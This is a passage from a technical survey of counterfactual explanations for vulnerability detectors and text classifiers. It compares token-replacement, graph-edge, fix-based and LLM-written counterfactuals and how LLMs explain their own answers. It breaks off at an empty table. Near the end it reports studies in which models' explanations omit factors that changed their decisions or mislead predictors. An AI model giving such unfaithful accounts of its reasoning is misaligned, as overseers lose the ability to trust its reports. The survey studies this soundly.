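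These are encouraging results from a very small study. Even if we treat the 30 judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 30 runs from about 70% to 95%. More importantly, nobody judged the predictions without explanations. The participants were experienced and could see the code, so they might have done nearly as well without the explanations. The paper also doesn't report how many of the alarms were true. If most were, someone who believed every alarm would have scored well too.

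Participants took an unreasonable explanation as the strongest sign of a false alarm. This is sensible if the model is at fault, but the fault can also lie in the generator that produced the explanation. Some of the explanations that participants rejected called methods that did not exist in the class. The masked language model had assigned these names high probability, and a check of names and types would have caught them. One participant also warned of confirmation bias, since readers may too easily believe an explanation that matches what they already suspect.

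A separate test used 30 diffs for which experts had recorded their reasons for a taint warning. Only 11 had a counterfactual that changed at most five tokens. For 10 of the 11, two of the paper's authors judged that at least one of the top five explanations overlapped with the experts' reasons by half or more. The paper reports this as about 90% agreement, but those 10 diffs are only a third of the original 30. Agreement with experts also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to the model, only that it is sensible.

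On the same 11 diffs, they compared the method with SEDC, which removes tokens instead of replacing them. An explanation had to match the experts' reasons to win, and the shorter one won if both did:

| | Replacing tokens | Removing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Diffs with an explanation | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Wins or ties | 10 | 2 |
| Average tokens changed, on the 7 diffs where both worked | 3.2 | 3.5 |

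The comparison is biased towards replacement, because the 11 diffs were apparently the ones for which replacement had worked. Diffs that only SEDC could explain would have been excluded. Where both methods worked, their explanations were about equally long. For one diff, SEDC needed to remove only one token, while replacement needed to change at least two. But removing a token often breaks a program's syntax, so the smaller edit may be less plausible.

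The search took about 30 seconds for small diffs and up to 10 minutes for very large ones. Cito and colleagues consider this acceptable if the explanations are computed in advance and attached to the code review, but too slow for a programmer who wants to explore alternatives interactively.

### Removing edges from a program graph

Many vulnerability detectors represent a program as a graph instead of a sequence of tokens. In a program dependence graph, each statement is a node. An edge goes from one statement to another if the second uses a value that the first set, or if the first controls whether the second runs.

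*Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains these detectors' predictions with CFExplainer, which looks for a few edges in the code's graph whose removal changes the label from vulnerable to safe. In one example, a function reads a size from a web server's reply and uses it to calculate how much data to write, without checking whether the size is negative. Removing the single edge between these two steps changes the label to safe, which directs the programmer to the unchecked size.

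Let A be the table of edges, with 1 where an edge exists and 0 elsewhere. CFExplainer gives every edge an adjustable number m and multiplies its entry in A by σ(m), which lies between 0 and 1. This produces a softened graph Ã. It then adjusts the numbers to minimise:

α · P(original label | Ã) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy between Ã and A)

The first term favors changes that alter the detector's prediction, and the second keeps the graph close to the original. CFExplainer then removes the edges with the lowest values, eight by default. It can also test every combination of these edges, which takes at most 255 calls to the detector. This finds the smallest valid change among them, a stronger guarantee than any of the text searches give. A smaller change may still exist elsewhere in the graph.

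Chu and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, meaning that they can only query the detector. But they minimise the formula by gradient descent, which requires derivatives of the detector's output, so the method won't work on a detector that only returns labels.

CFExplainer's main weakness is plausibility, because it removes the edge between two statements but leaves both statements in place. No real program has such a graph, since the value still flows from one statement to the other as long as both are there. Removing edges is like deleting words from a text, and it can change a fragile detector's prediction for the same bad reasons. The programmer also has to work out what code change would correspond to the missing edge.

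Chu and colleagues tested CFExplainer on four detectors with accuracies of 71% to 72%, using only vulnerable functions that the detectors had labelled correctly. In 54% to 61% of cases, CFExplainer picked out statements that the real fix had changed. The best of six methods that score the importance of parts of the graph reached 53% to 61%, so CFExplainer's advantage ranged from nothing to about five percentage points. Only about one in seven of the statements CFExplainer picked out were part of the fix.

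Like the comparison with experts' reasons, this test measures whether an explanation finds the flaw, not whether it is faithful to the detector. Chu and colleagues also measured how often removing the chosen edges changed the prediction, which is equivalent to the flip rate. CFExplainer did better than the other methods on this measure for all four detectors, as expected, since it is the only one that searches for flips.

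### Counterfactual programs that test or train a model

Other researchers use "counterfactual" for changed programs that do not explain any single prediction. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) presents do-code, which estimates how a property of programs affects a model's performance on average. It compares paired collections of programs, such as buggy functions and their fixed versions, while controlling for other differences. In one case, bugginess was strongly associated with how well a model predicted the code, but the estimated effect of the bugs was only about −0.0002. The number of subwords in each function explained the association.

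Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, test models that complete unfinished programs. They change a program in ways that should not affect a competent model:

- swapping the two branches of an if-else statement and negating its condition
- reordering statements that do not depend on each other
- giving variables random names, or shuffling the existing names
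- giving a variable a new name from the point where the program assigns it a second value

They then cut the original and the changed program at the same place, let the model complete both, and run tests on the results. The average mutation effect is the share of cases in which one completion passes and the other fails. For ten models from 2023 or earlier, it ranged from about 5% to 34%. Reordering independent statements generally had the smallest effect.

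These edits pass the strongest check in the table above, because Hooda and colleagues compile every changed solution and run its tests before cutting it. It is less certain that the edits are natural. The researchers defend random five-letter variable names on the grounds that deliberately obscured programs contain them, but a model for ordinary code will rarely see such programs. Even swapping branches can make code less familiar. In the training data of StarCoder, one of the models, the operator `>` was 3.8 times as common as its opposite, `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the pass rate by 16.9 points, while the reverse change lowered it by only 1.5 points. The test may therefore measure the code's familiarity as well as the model's understanding of it.

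A counterfactual explanation has to change the prediction, whereas Hooda and colleagues hope their edits leave the result unchanged. They note that Cito and colleagues' edits are better suited to explaining individual inputs, and their own to testing whether a model has learned a concept.

In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) used counterfactuals to train a detector of vulnerable code. They took 13,778 functions from PrimeVul, of which 429 were vulnerable, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one to reverse its label with as few changes as possible. A detector trained only on the original functions was right 51.8% of the time on a balanced test set. Replacing 40% of the training data with rewritten functions raised this to 97.8%.

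The test set consists of the same kind of pairs, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini had edited about 97% of the vulnerable functions and only about 3% of the safe ones, so a classifier could be right about 97% of the time just by recognising its edits. Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of function during training, which should reduce reliance on this shortcut, but a model can memorise a few hundred repeated functions.

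Such a shortcut is possible because AI-written code has a recognisable style. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions, one written by a person and the other by an AI model from the same description. The AI versions were about half as long and more formulaic, and measures of naturalness separated the two groups. Small AI edits to human code will be harder to spot than whole AI-written functions, but the risk applies to any large language model that writes counterfactuals for code.

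Checking a function in isolation can miss problems in the code that calls it. In one published rewrite, GPT-4o-mini made a safe function vulnerable by adding a parameter for user input. The function still parses, but any code that calls it with the old parameters will no longer compile. *VISION* uses the rewritten functions only to train and test the detector. Its explanations come from a separate tool that scores parts of the program graph by importance.

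### Real fixes as counterfactuals

When programmers repair a security flaw, they create a second version of the function. This fixed version is plausible because someone wrote it for a real project, and it usually differs little from the vulnerable one. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found that 97.9% of the changed blocks in PrimeVul's training set contain at most 128 tokens. Such blocks can still be far longer than the five-token limit in the Facebook test.

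If the fix works, the correct answer also changes, which is the condition that Cito and colleagues could not enforce. But the detector's prediction may not change, and the two versions form a counterfactual explanation only if the detector labels them differently.

Detectors often rate the fixed version of a function as more likely to be vulnerable than the vulnerable version. Bian and colleagues measured how often a detector gives the vulnerable version the higher probability of being vulnerable. Guessing would score 50%. Four common models, including CodeBERT, scored below that on PrimeVul. When the fix made the function more than 15% longer, CodeBERT scored 25.8%.

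The main cause is length. Longer functions in PrimeVul are more likely to be vulnerable, and 81.1% of fixes make the function longer, usually because they add checks. In one case, a fix added missing length checks to a function that reads ZIP files. CodeBERT flagged the fixed version as vulnerable but not the original. When Bian and colleagues instead added wordless comments with the same number of tokens to the original, CodeBERT flagged that version too.

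The version with comments explains CodeBERT's behaviour better than the real fix does. Comments don't affect what a program does, so only the added length or the comment symbols can have changed the prediction. Anyone who saw only the fix might have looked for something suspicious in the new checks. Adding comments also violates the condition on the correct answer, since the function is as vulnerable as before. A method that enforced that condition would have discarded this edit.

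Some edits cannot affect the prediction. CodeBERT processes only the first 510 tokens of a function. In the training set, 79% of the fixes to vulnerable functions longer than 4,000 tokens lie entirely beyond that point, so CodeBERT receives the same input before and after the fix. Anyone who generates counterfactuals for long programs should first check which part the model processes.

Bian and colleagues used the pairs to train a better detector, CFVul. It takes the whole function as input, and they trained it to give the vulnerable version the higher probability when both versions have the same stated length. When predicting, it averages its outputs over a fixed set of lengths instead of using the real one. It ranked 59.4% of the PrimeVul pairs correctly, which was the best result in their comparison but not far above chance.

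Such pairs exist only for flaws that someone has already repaired. They are useful for testing and training detectors, but a programmer who receives a warning about new code has no fixed version to compare it with, so a person or a tool has to write one.

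## Asking language models to write counterfactuals

A large language model can write a counterfactual from a one-paragraph instruction, without training for the task. People use this ability in two ways. In the first, the language model edits a text to explain the prediction of a separate classifier. In the second, it explains its own answer to a question by editing the question to show what would have changed that answer.

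Fluency is now easy to achieve in both cases, because a language model learns to continue text in likely ways, so most of what it writes reads well. Validity is harder, since that training doesn't teach the model which edits change a particular classifier's prediction. Sparsity is also harder, because a prompted language model rewrites the whole text and may rephrase any part of it, whereas MiCE changes only the text in its gaps. Asked to make "The film is slow but moving" negative, a language model might well produce edit C ("slow and dull") instead of the sparser edit B ("slow but dull").

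*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) measured this difference on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Edits from a plain request to Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 51, compared with 100 for MiCE's edits, but flipped only 45% of the labels, compared with 85% for MiCE's.

A fluent edit can still be implausible. One model was prompted to change the topic of a news item about IBM building the world's fastest supercomputer. It wrote that IBM, "the tennis giant", had created the world's fastest serve. The result is grammatical but absurd, and the classifier still labelled it as science and technology.

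Researchers have to run the explained model on every edited text, because a language model's claim that an edit changes the prediction is not evidence that it does. When a model explains its own answer, this test needs a new conversation that contains only the edited question. The old conversation also contains the model's first answer and the request to change it, and either could influence its new answer.

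### Prompting without consulting the classifier

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of prompting a language model to explain a classifier, together called FIZLE. One, the naive prompt, gives the classifier's label for a text and asks for minimal edits that would change the label. It also defines "counterfactual explanation" in one sentence and asks for the new text between tags, so that a program can extract it.

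In the guided version, the language model first lists the words that caused the label, then changes a minimal set of those words and nothing else. This resembles the first two steps of the older methods, but FIZLE's list of influential words is a guess, because the language model is given only the text and the label. FIZLE also leaves out the last two steps. It runs the classifier on the finished edit to compute a score, not to reject failed edits or look for smaller ones.

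Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried both prompts with seven language models on film reviews, news articles and SNLI. The guided prompt produced smaller edits in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but the naive prompt flipped more labels in 17. With GPT-4o on film reviews, the guided edits flipped 94% of the labels with a normalised edit distance of 0.39, and the naive edits flipped almost all of them with a distance of 0.56. An edit that large resembles edit D, the complete rewrite, more than edit B. On SNLI, every version flipped fewer labels than Polyjuice.

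The prompts also tell the language model that the classifier's label is correct, and the test used only texts that the classifier labeled correctly. The results therefore don't cover wrong predictions, which are often the ones people most want explained.

### Giving the language model information about the classifier

Nguyen and colleagues compared two simple ways of bringing the classifier back into the process. Classifier-guided generation uses gradients to find the 25% of words that most affect the classifier's prediction, and lists them in the prompt before the language model makes its edit. In classifier-guided validation, the language model writes several candidates (5 for a film review, 10 for an SNLI pair) and the classifier labels each one. The method returns the candidate that flips the label with the fewest token edits, or the closest unsuccessful candidate if none flips it.

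These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator:

| Method | Reviews: flip rate | Reviews: tokens edited | SNLI: flip rate | SNLI: tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with one example | 0.93 | 46.2 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| Important words in the prompt | 0.94 | 45.4 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| Candidates checked by the classifier | 0.99 | 34.6 | 0.84 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.00 | 32.7 | 0.73 | 3.3 |
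| MiCE | 1.00 | 38.5 | 0.85 | 5.6 |

Most of the improvement came from checking the candidates, which matched MiCE's flip rates almost exactly, with smaller edits and without training the generator. Listing the important words made little difference on the reviews and lowered the flip rate on SNLI.

The language models did use the lists. On SNLI, the share of listed words that they changed rose from 40% or less to between 70% and 75%. But the changes often didn't help to change the label. In one negative review, GPT-4o-mini replaced "look" with "glance" and "matches" with "fits", and the label stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the words that led to the current label may not be the ones to change to get a different label.

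Generating more candidates does not always produce a label flip. If each SNLI candidate had an independent 45% chance of flipping the label, at least one of ten would succeed for about 99.7% of inputs (1 − 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.997). The actual figure was 84%, so the failures must cluster on certain inputs, for which the language model repeatedly proposes edits that don't change the classifier's prediction.

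### Retrying with feedback

The method iFlip deals with failures by sending them back. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, describe the loop:

1. The language model edits the text towards a target label.
2. The classifier labels the edited text. If it gives the target label, iFlip stops and returns the edit.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives the failed edit with some feedback and tries again, up to five times.

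They tested three kinds of feedback. The first is the classifier's confidence in its label. The second is a list of important words from SHAP, LIME or two other scoring methods. The third is a critique written by the language model itself. Another version combines the confidence, the SHAP words and the critique.

The table gives the flip rate with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and BERT as the classifier. The figure in brackets is the similarity between the sentence vectors of the original and the edit:

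| Method | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, naive prompt | 0.924 (0.868) | 0.416 (0.707) | 0.402 (0.903) | 0.534 (0.929) |
| Important words in the prompt | 0.887 (0.869) | 0.526 (0.694) | 0.307 (0.846) | 0.271 (0.937) |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.996 (0.895) | 0.900 (0.527) | 0.566 (0.821) | 0.680 (0.861) |
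| iFlip, combined feedback | 1.000 (0.896) | 0.975 (0.460) | 0.592 (0.858) | 0.602 (0.931) |

The iFlip paper reports that, averaged over all settings, the method raised validity by 78.8% relative to earlier methods and lowered similarity by 4.95%. On news topics, however, similarity fell much more, from about 0.7 to about 0.5. Similarity of sentence vectors is also a poor measure of sparsity, since a paraphrase that changes most of the words can still score well.

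The feedback itself seems to matter less than the chance to try again. With the smaller generator OLMo 2 7B, Wang, Wang and Feldhus compared real feedback with none, and with lists of words chosen at random:

| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
| Random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
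| Confidence | 0.964 | 0.784 | 0.660 | 0.826 |
| Important words (SHAP) | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.760 |
| Written critique | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.770 |

FIZLE's single attempt with the same generator flipped 30.8% of the news labels. Retrying without feedback reached 74.2%, and the best feedback in the table added only six points. For the first sentence of SNLI pairs, random words did better than any real feedback. Accurate word lists had a clearer effect on sparsity. Pointing the language model to the most important words instead of the least important raised the flip rate by only about 1% on average, but reduced the edits by 11%.

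On film reviews, iFlip usually succeeded on its first attempt with OLMo, averaging 0.13 refinement rounds per review. FIZLE, which makes a single attempt, flipped only 58.5% of the labels. iFlip's first attempts probably succeeded more often because its opening prompt includes a hint written for the task.

### When further rounds undo a success

Stopping at the first flip is important to iFlip's success. When Wang, Wang and Feldhus let all the rounds run instead, the flip rate with confidence feedback fell from 0.964 to 0.677 on film reviews and from 0.660 to 0.340 for the first sentence of SNLI pairs.

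In one example, BERT labels a pair of sentences neutral, and the goal is to change the label to contradiction. The first sentence, which is the one to be edited, is "A man making designs in the dirt outside", and the second describes a man in a robe making designs on the ground. The first edit replaces "outside" with "outdoors" and leaves the label unchanged. The second edit, "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", changes the label to contradiction. The third keeps the man cleaning the carpet but adds the man in the robe working outside, which changes the label back to neutral. By the fifth round, the sentence has grown from 8 words to 40 and includes a remark that this is a total contradiction, but BERT still labels the pair neutral.

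Stopping at the second round would have kept a valid edit, but not a sparse one, since the edit shares only "A man" with the original. Two of the published prompts ask the language model to shrink a successful edit by staying as close as possible to the original without losing the new label. But with confidence feedback, the extra rounds made the edited film reviews less similar to the originals and less valid. The greedy search described earlier is a safer way to shrink an edit, because it always keeps the label flip it has already found.

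### Whether the edits explain the classifier

Suppose a classifier relies on the score at the end of a review, as the one in the MiCE experiments did. A language model asked to make an enthusiastic review negative will probably rewrite the praise and may also change the score. If it changes both, the label flips, and the reader concludes that the classifier responded to the praise. The edit is valid, but it reflects what the language model has learned about film reviews and does little to explain this classifier.

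Nguyen and colleagues looked for this problem with a classifier that gets things backwards. They trained a simple logistic regression on film reviews with the labels swapped, so that its answers were right only 17% of the time, and prompted the language models to follow the swapped labels. The flip rates compare as follows with those for the accurate BERT classifier:

| Method | Llama 3.1, accurate | Llama 3.1, reversed | GPT-4o-mini, accurate | GPT-4o-mini, reversed |
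|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important words in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Candidates checked by the classifier | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

They conclude that the language models rely on their own knowledge instead of following the classifier. When a prompt asks for "positive", the model tends to write positive text, although this classifier would need negative text to predict that label.

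The conclusion is probably right, but the test is crude. The two classifiers differ in type as well as accuracy, which could explain part of the drop. A reversed classifier also relies on much the same words as a normal one, so the test mainly measures whether a language model can follow reversed labels. Using a classifier with normal labels and a known shortcut, such as the closing score, would show more directly whether the edits find what the classifier relies on. Checking the candidates raised the flip rate, but it can only select from the edits the language model generated.

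In the iFlip experiments, Wang, Wang and Feldhus also tested whether edits written to flip BERT's predictions would flip RoBERTa's. With Llama 3.3 70B and confidence feedback, the flip rate fell only from 0.890 to 0.804 on news topics, and it rose from 0.580 to 0.654 for edits to the first sentence of SNLI pairs. An edit that captured something peculiar to BERT should do worse on RoBERTa. Two classifiers trained for the same task will respond to many of the same features, which would produce some transfer anyway, but this much suggests that the edits mostly change what the text means.

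The user study for iFlip also rewards edits whose new text justifies the new label, since that is what raters were asked to judge. The study was tiny, with three people rating edits of ten news items on a scale of 1 to 6. For overall satisfaction, iFlip with written critiques averaged 5.13, FIZLE 2.93 and the method that lists important words 2.67, and the other two ratings showed similar gaps. The instructions gave the example of a company that "reported lower profits this sports quarter", which the classifier moves from business to sports, and suggested a score of 1 or 2 because the text is still about business. But that edit is an excellent explanation of the classifier, because adding one word reveals that the classifier responds to "sports" regardless of what the sentence is about.

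### Asking a model to explain its own answer

A model might avoid this problem when it explains its own answers, because the knowledge behind both the edit and the answer is its own. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tests whether it does, using tasks small enough to list every possible input.

There were three yes-or-no tasks:

- whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education (1,920 possible inputs)
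- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936)

The researchers first had each model answer for every input, written out as a sentence, to find exactly where its answer changes. After each answer, they asked the model to revise the input so that it would give the other answer. They then gave the model the revised input in a new context. They tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

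The distance between two inputs was Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages over the p features:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zⱼ − z′ⱼ| / rangeⱼ

A distance of 1 separates opposite corners of the dataset. If z′ is the model's proposal and z* is the closest input that really flips its answer, then:

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old, and the closest input for which it predicts a high income is the same person at 34. If the model proposes an age of 50 instead, the age difference of 20 is divided by the age range of 79 (17 to 96) and then by the number of features, two, which gives a distance of (20/79)/2 ≈ 0.13. The smallest valid edit has a distance of 0.03, so the excess is about 0.10. A reader of the explanation would wrongly suppose that a 40-year-old might still get the low prediction.

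When prompted only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always flipped their answers but changed the inputs much more than necessary. On the income task, mean validity was 97.14%. The reasoning model o3 reached 100% on all three tasks, with mean excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. To make a house expensive, it set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. That edit works for any cheap house, just as edit D works for any positive review.

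When the prompt asked for the smallest edit and explained how to measure it, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. Mean validity on the income task fell to 36.30%. Across all tasks, the share of edits that were exactly minimal rose only from 2.89% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The valid edits had small excess distances, between 0.01 and 0.02 for o3, but this is partly a selection effect, because a small edit succeeds only if the input was already close to the decision boundary.

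An invalid edit is arguably worse than an excessive one because it leads people to believe something false about the model. For example, a doctor may be told that the model would have predicted low risk at a slightly lower blood pressure when it would not have.

### What goes wrong

The researchers ruled out several simple causes. Twenty rewordings of the prompts and three other distance measures made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers were also stable enough to explain. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, 91.4% of the failed edits failed under every wording.

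Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was always right and the DeepSeek models were right at least 98% of the time. Yet these models were no better than the others at producing edits that were both valid and small.

DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning suggests another cause. In 30 randomly chosen cases from the house price task, the model compared distances sensibly but never predicted its own answer for the edited house. It often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that it could not inspect. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer for each candidate, validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the predictions were often wrong.

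They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for correctly predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation. A model that could query a fresh copy of itself would not need to make this prediction, but the task would then be the same as explaining any other classifier. On these small tasks, a program that tries every input finds the exact answer in at most 1,936 queries.

### Whether larger models do better

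Kalyvas and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the evidence for each label. Each model labelled a text, edited it to change its own label, and then labelled the edited text separately.

The flip rate rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). On film reviews, it rose from 4.2% for the smallest Llama model to 89.3% for the largest. Larger models also made more of their changes within the passages people marked as evidence.

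The experiments also varied the prompt. In one version, the model labels the text and then edits it in the same conversation, so it can see its earlier answer. In another, which follows the guided form of FIZLE, the model first names the words behind its label and then changes only those. Naming the words first gave the smallest edits in 15 of 20 settings. It also gave the edits that best matched the human evidence in 15 of 20.

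Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better but makes them less faithful, meaning that fewer edits flip the label. Their results only partly support this. Naming the words first lowered the flip rate in only 9 of the 20 settings compared with the basic prompt, and its average across all 20 was slightly higher, at 62.9% versus 61.8%. The average was 65.4% when the model could see its earlier answer. The largest drops from naming the words first were for the smallest Llama model on e-SNLI, from 22.4% to 10.8%, and for the largest Qwen model on film reviews, from 94.0% to 82.9%. Still, smaller and more human-looking edits were not better evidence of what drove the label.

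*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by contrast, finds no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. The range of models explains part of the disagreement. All seven models in that study have at least 27 billion parameters or are large commercial models, whereas much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found happens below 27 billion. Their results level off in larger models. Averaged over the three prompts, Llama 8B flipped 90.0% of its film review labels and Llama 70B flipped 89.3%, and Qwen did not improve between 32 and 72 billion parameters on either task.

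The tasks also differ in whether a model has to predict its own behavior. A capable model can flip its own label by writing a negative review, which only requires common knowledge of roughly what such reviews look like, but common knowledge doesn't include the exact age at which a particular model starts to predict a high income.

Differences in how the studies measure edits widen the gap further. In a review, replacing "moving" with either "dull" or "unbearable" counts as one changed word, so overshooting doesn't increase the measured distance. In a table, raising an age by 20 years counts as five times as large a change as raising it by 4. Kalyvas and colleagues also had no way to find the smallest valid edit to a review, so they could measure only how close an edit was to the original. The studies share only one measure, whether a model can flip the label when it is free to overshoot,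 and they roughly agree that large models usually can.

### Evidence on newer models

Newer models have since replaced all 17 models in the two studies. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of self-written counterfactuals on this year's frontier models, so it is unclear whether these models still make larger edits than needed or edits too small to change the prediction.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to explain their predictions in ordinary prose, then measured how much each explanation helped other models predict the first model's answers to similar cases. Every model's explanations helped on average, but between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, misled all the predicting models into a wrong answer. Larger Qwen 3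 models gave more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the relationship no longer holds above a modest level of capability, which fits the levelling off in the results of Kalyvas and colleagues.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited scenarios in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o3 had to make decisions. Some edits substantially changed the decisions, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. A model that doesn't notice a factor affecting its decision is unlikely to edit that factor when asked to write a counterfactual.

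Training may supply the missing self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model investigates another. The investigator looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and samples new responses to measure how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The edit is sparse and plausible, and the repeated sampling shows that the drop in errors is not due to chance.

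They then used the results to train a model to predict whether a proposed edit would change its behaviour. The model was given its own earlier response along with the edit. Training improved these predictions considerably, including on prompts from a different source and on a different kind of test, in which the edit removes a planted hint.

Such training might only teach a model facts about its original behaviour, which would go out of date as the training changed it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests this by training a model on explanations of its original behaviour and checking whether its new explanations better fit the original model or the trained one. The new explanations followed the changes in behaviour, even though the training examples stayed fixed. Neither study asked the trained models to write counterfactuals. Karvonen and colleagues also note that anyone with access to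 a model can run it on the edited input instead of asking it to predict the result.

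## Choosing when plausibility, sparsity and validity conflict

Several edits to the same input may change the prediction, and the best edit often differs from one constraint to another. Edit B ("slow but dull") changes only one word, but it leaves "but" joining two complaints. Edit C ("slow and dull") reads naturally but changes two words. Sparsity and plausibility conflict because changing one word can make a neighbouring word sound wrong.

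Validity can conflict with sparsity too. Language models asked for the smallest possible edit often proposed one too small to change their answer, and in the CREST experiments a second classifier did not assign the intended label to many of the smallest edits. Invalid edits don't explain the model's answer, so it makes sense to discard them first and then weigh only plausibility against sparsity.

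### A single score

One way to weigh them is to add them up and choose the valid edit with the lowest total:

score(x′) = (share of words changed) + λ · ln( PPL(x′) / PPL(x) )

PPL is perplexity, and the weight λ sets how much plausibility counts. With the perplexities assumed earlier for the running example, the scores are:

| Edit | Share changed | Perplexity ratio | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 |
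|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow but qx | 0.17 | 22.5 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 6.39 |
| B: slow but dull | 0.17 | 2.25 | **0.25** | 0.57 | 1.79 |
| C: slow and dull | 0.33 | 1.125 | 0.34 | **0.39** | 0.57 |
| D: complete rewrite | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.86 | **0.42** |

B and C tie when 0.167 + 0.811λ = 0.333 + 0.118λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.24. B is best below that value, C from there to about 1.64, and D above 1.64. A is never best when λ is above zero.

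These thresholds are easier to judge as the increase in probability needed to justify changing one more word. If the edits leave the length of the text unchanged, the sparsity and plausibility terms are averages over the same number of words, so the length cancels out when we compare two edits. Changing one more word then improves the objective if it makes the whole text more than e^(1/λ) times as probable. That factor is about 64 at λ = 0.24 but only 2.7 at λ = 1, which swapping a rare word for a common one can easily achieve. Values of λ well below 1 therefore seem safer.

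D wins at high values of λ because it is more predictable than the original. This makes its logarithm negative, so D gets a better score for being bland. Counting negative logarithms as zero would mostly fix this, since D would then win only above λ ≈ 5.7.

### A hard limit instead

The alternative is to reject every edit whose perplexity ratio exceeds some limit, such as 1.5, and choose the remaining edit with the fewest changes. A and B exceed this limit. Of C and D, C changes fewer words, so the rule selects C.

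The choice depends on which quantity the limit applies to. TCE-SEARCH also uses a limit of 1.5, but applies it to the ratio of average losses. B is within that limit, so B would be chosen.

A hard limit is easier to explain to a reader than a weight, and it gives the same guarantee for every explanation. It can also select compromises that the score never would. Suppose a fifth edit changed three words and had a perplexity of 42. Either C or D would score better than it at every value of λ, but a limit of 1.1 on the perplexity ratio would rule out C and select the new edit.

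The disadvantages are that some inputs may get no explanation, and that the limit weakens as the text gets longer unless it applies only to a window around the edit.

### Both approaches on tables and images

Researchers have worked out the two approaches most fully for data other than text. Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *S-CFE*, state the version with hard limits as follows:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² subject to f(x′) = y′, q(x′) ≥ τ, and at most m features changed

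Here q estimates how densely real examples of the target class lie around x′. This problem is hard to solve, because q is an irregular function and the cap on changed features forces a search through combinations. They therefore also give a version with penalties:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + γ · (classification loss) − ω · q(x′) + β · (number of features changed)

The experiments set a hard limit on the number of changes and use penalties to encourage validity and plausibility. After each gradient step, the program keeps roughly the m largest changes and undoes the others.

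On a neural network that predicts house prices from 12 features, S-CFE changed two features, as instructed, while an earlier method with a softer sparsity penalty changed 6.9 on average. S-CFE's counterfactuals were also slightly more typical of real data, but they were further from the original inputs. On a simpler model, a cap of one feature gave average distances of 2.5 to 3.1, compared with 1.6 for a method that changed 1.13 features on average, because a feature has to change more to flip the prediction alone.

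Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, tested both approaches within one program, LiCE. It measures plausibility with a sum-product network, which builds the probability of a whole record from sums and products of simple distributions. One version of LiCE requires the changed record to be at least as likely as the median training record. Another has no floor but subtracts 0.1 times the log-likelihood from the distance it minimises. A third ignores likelihood during the search. All of them finally pick the likeliest of up to ten solutions. These are the results on two credit datasets, with 500 cases each:

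| Dataset | Version | Cases answered | Negative log-likelihood (lower is more plausible) | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
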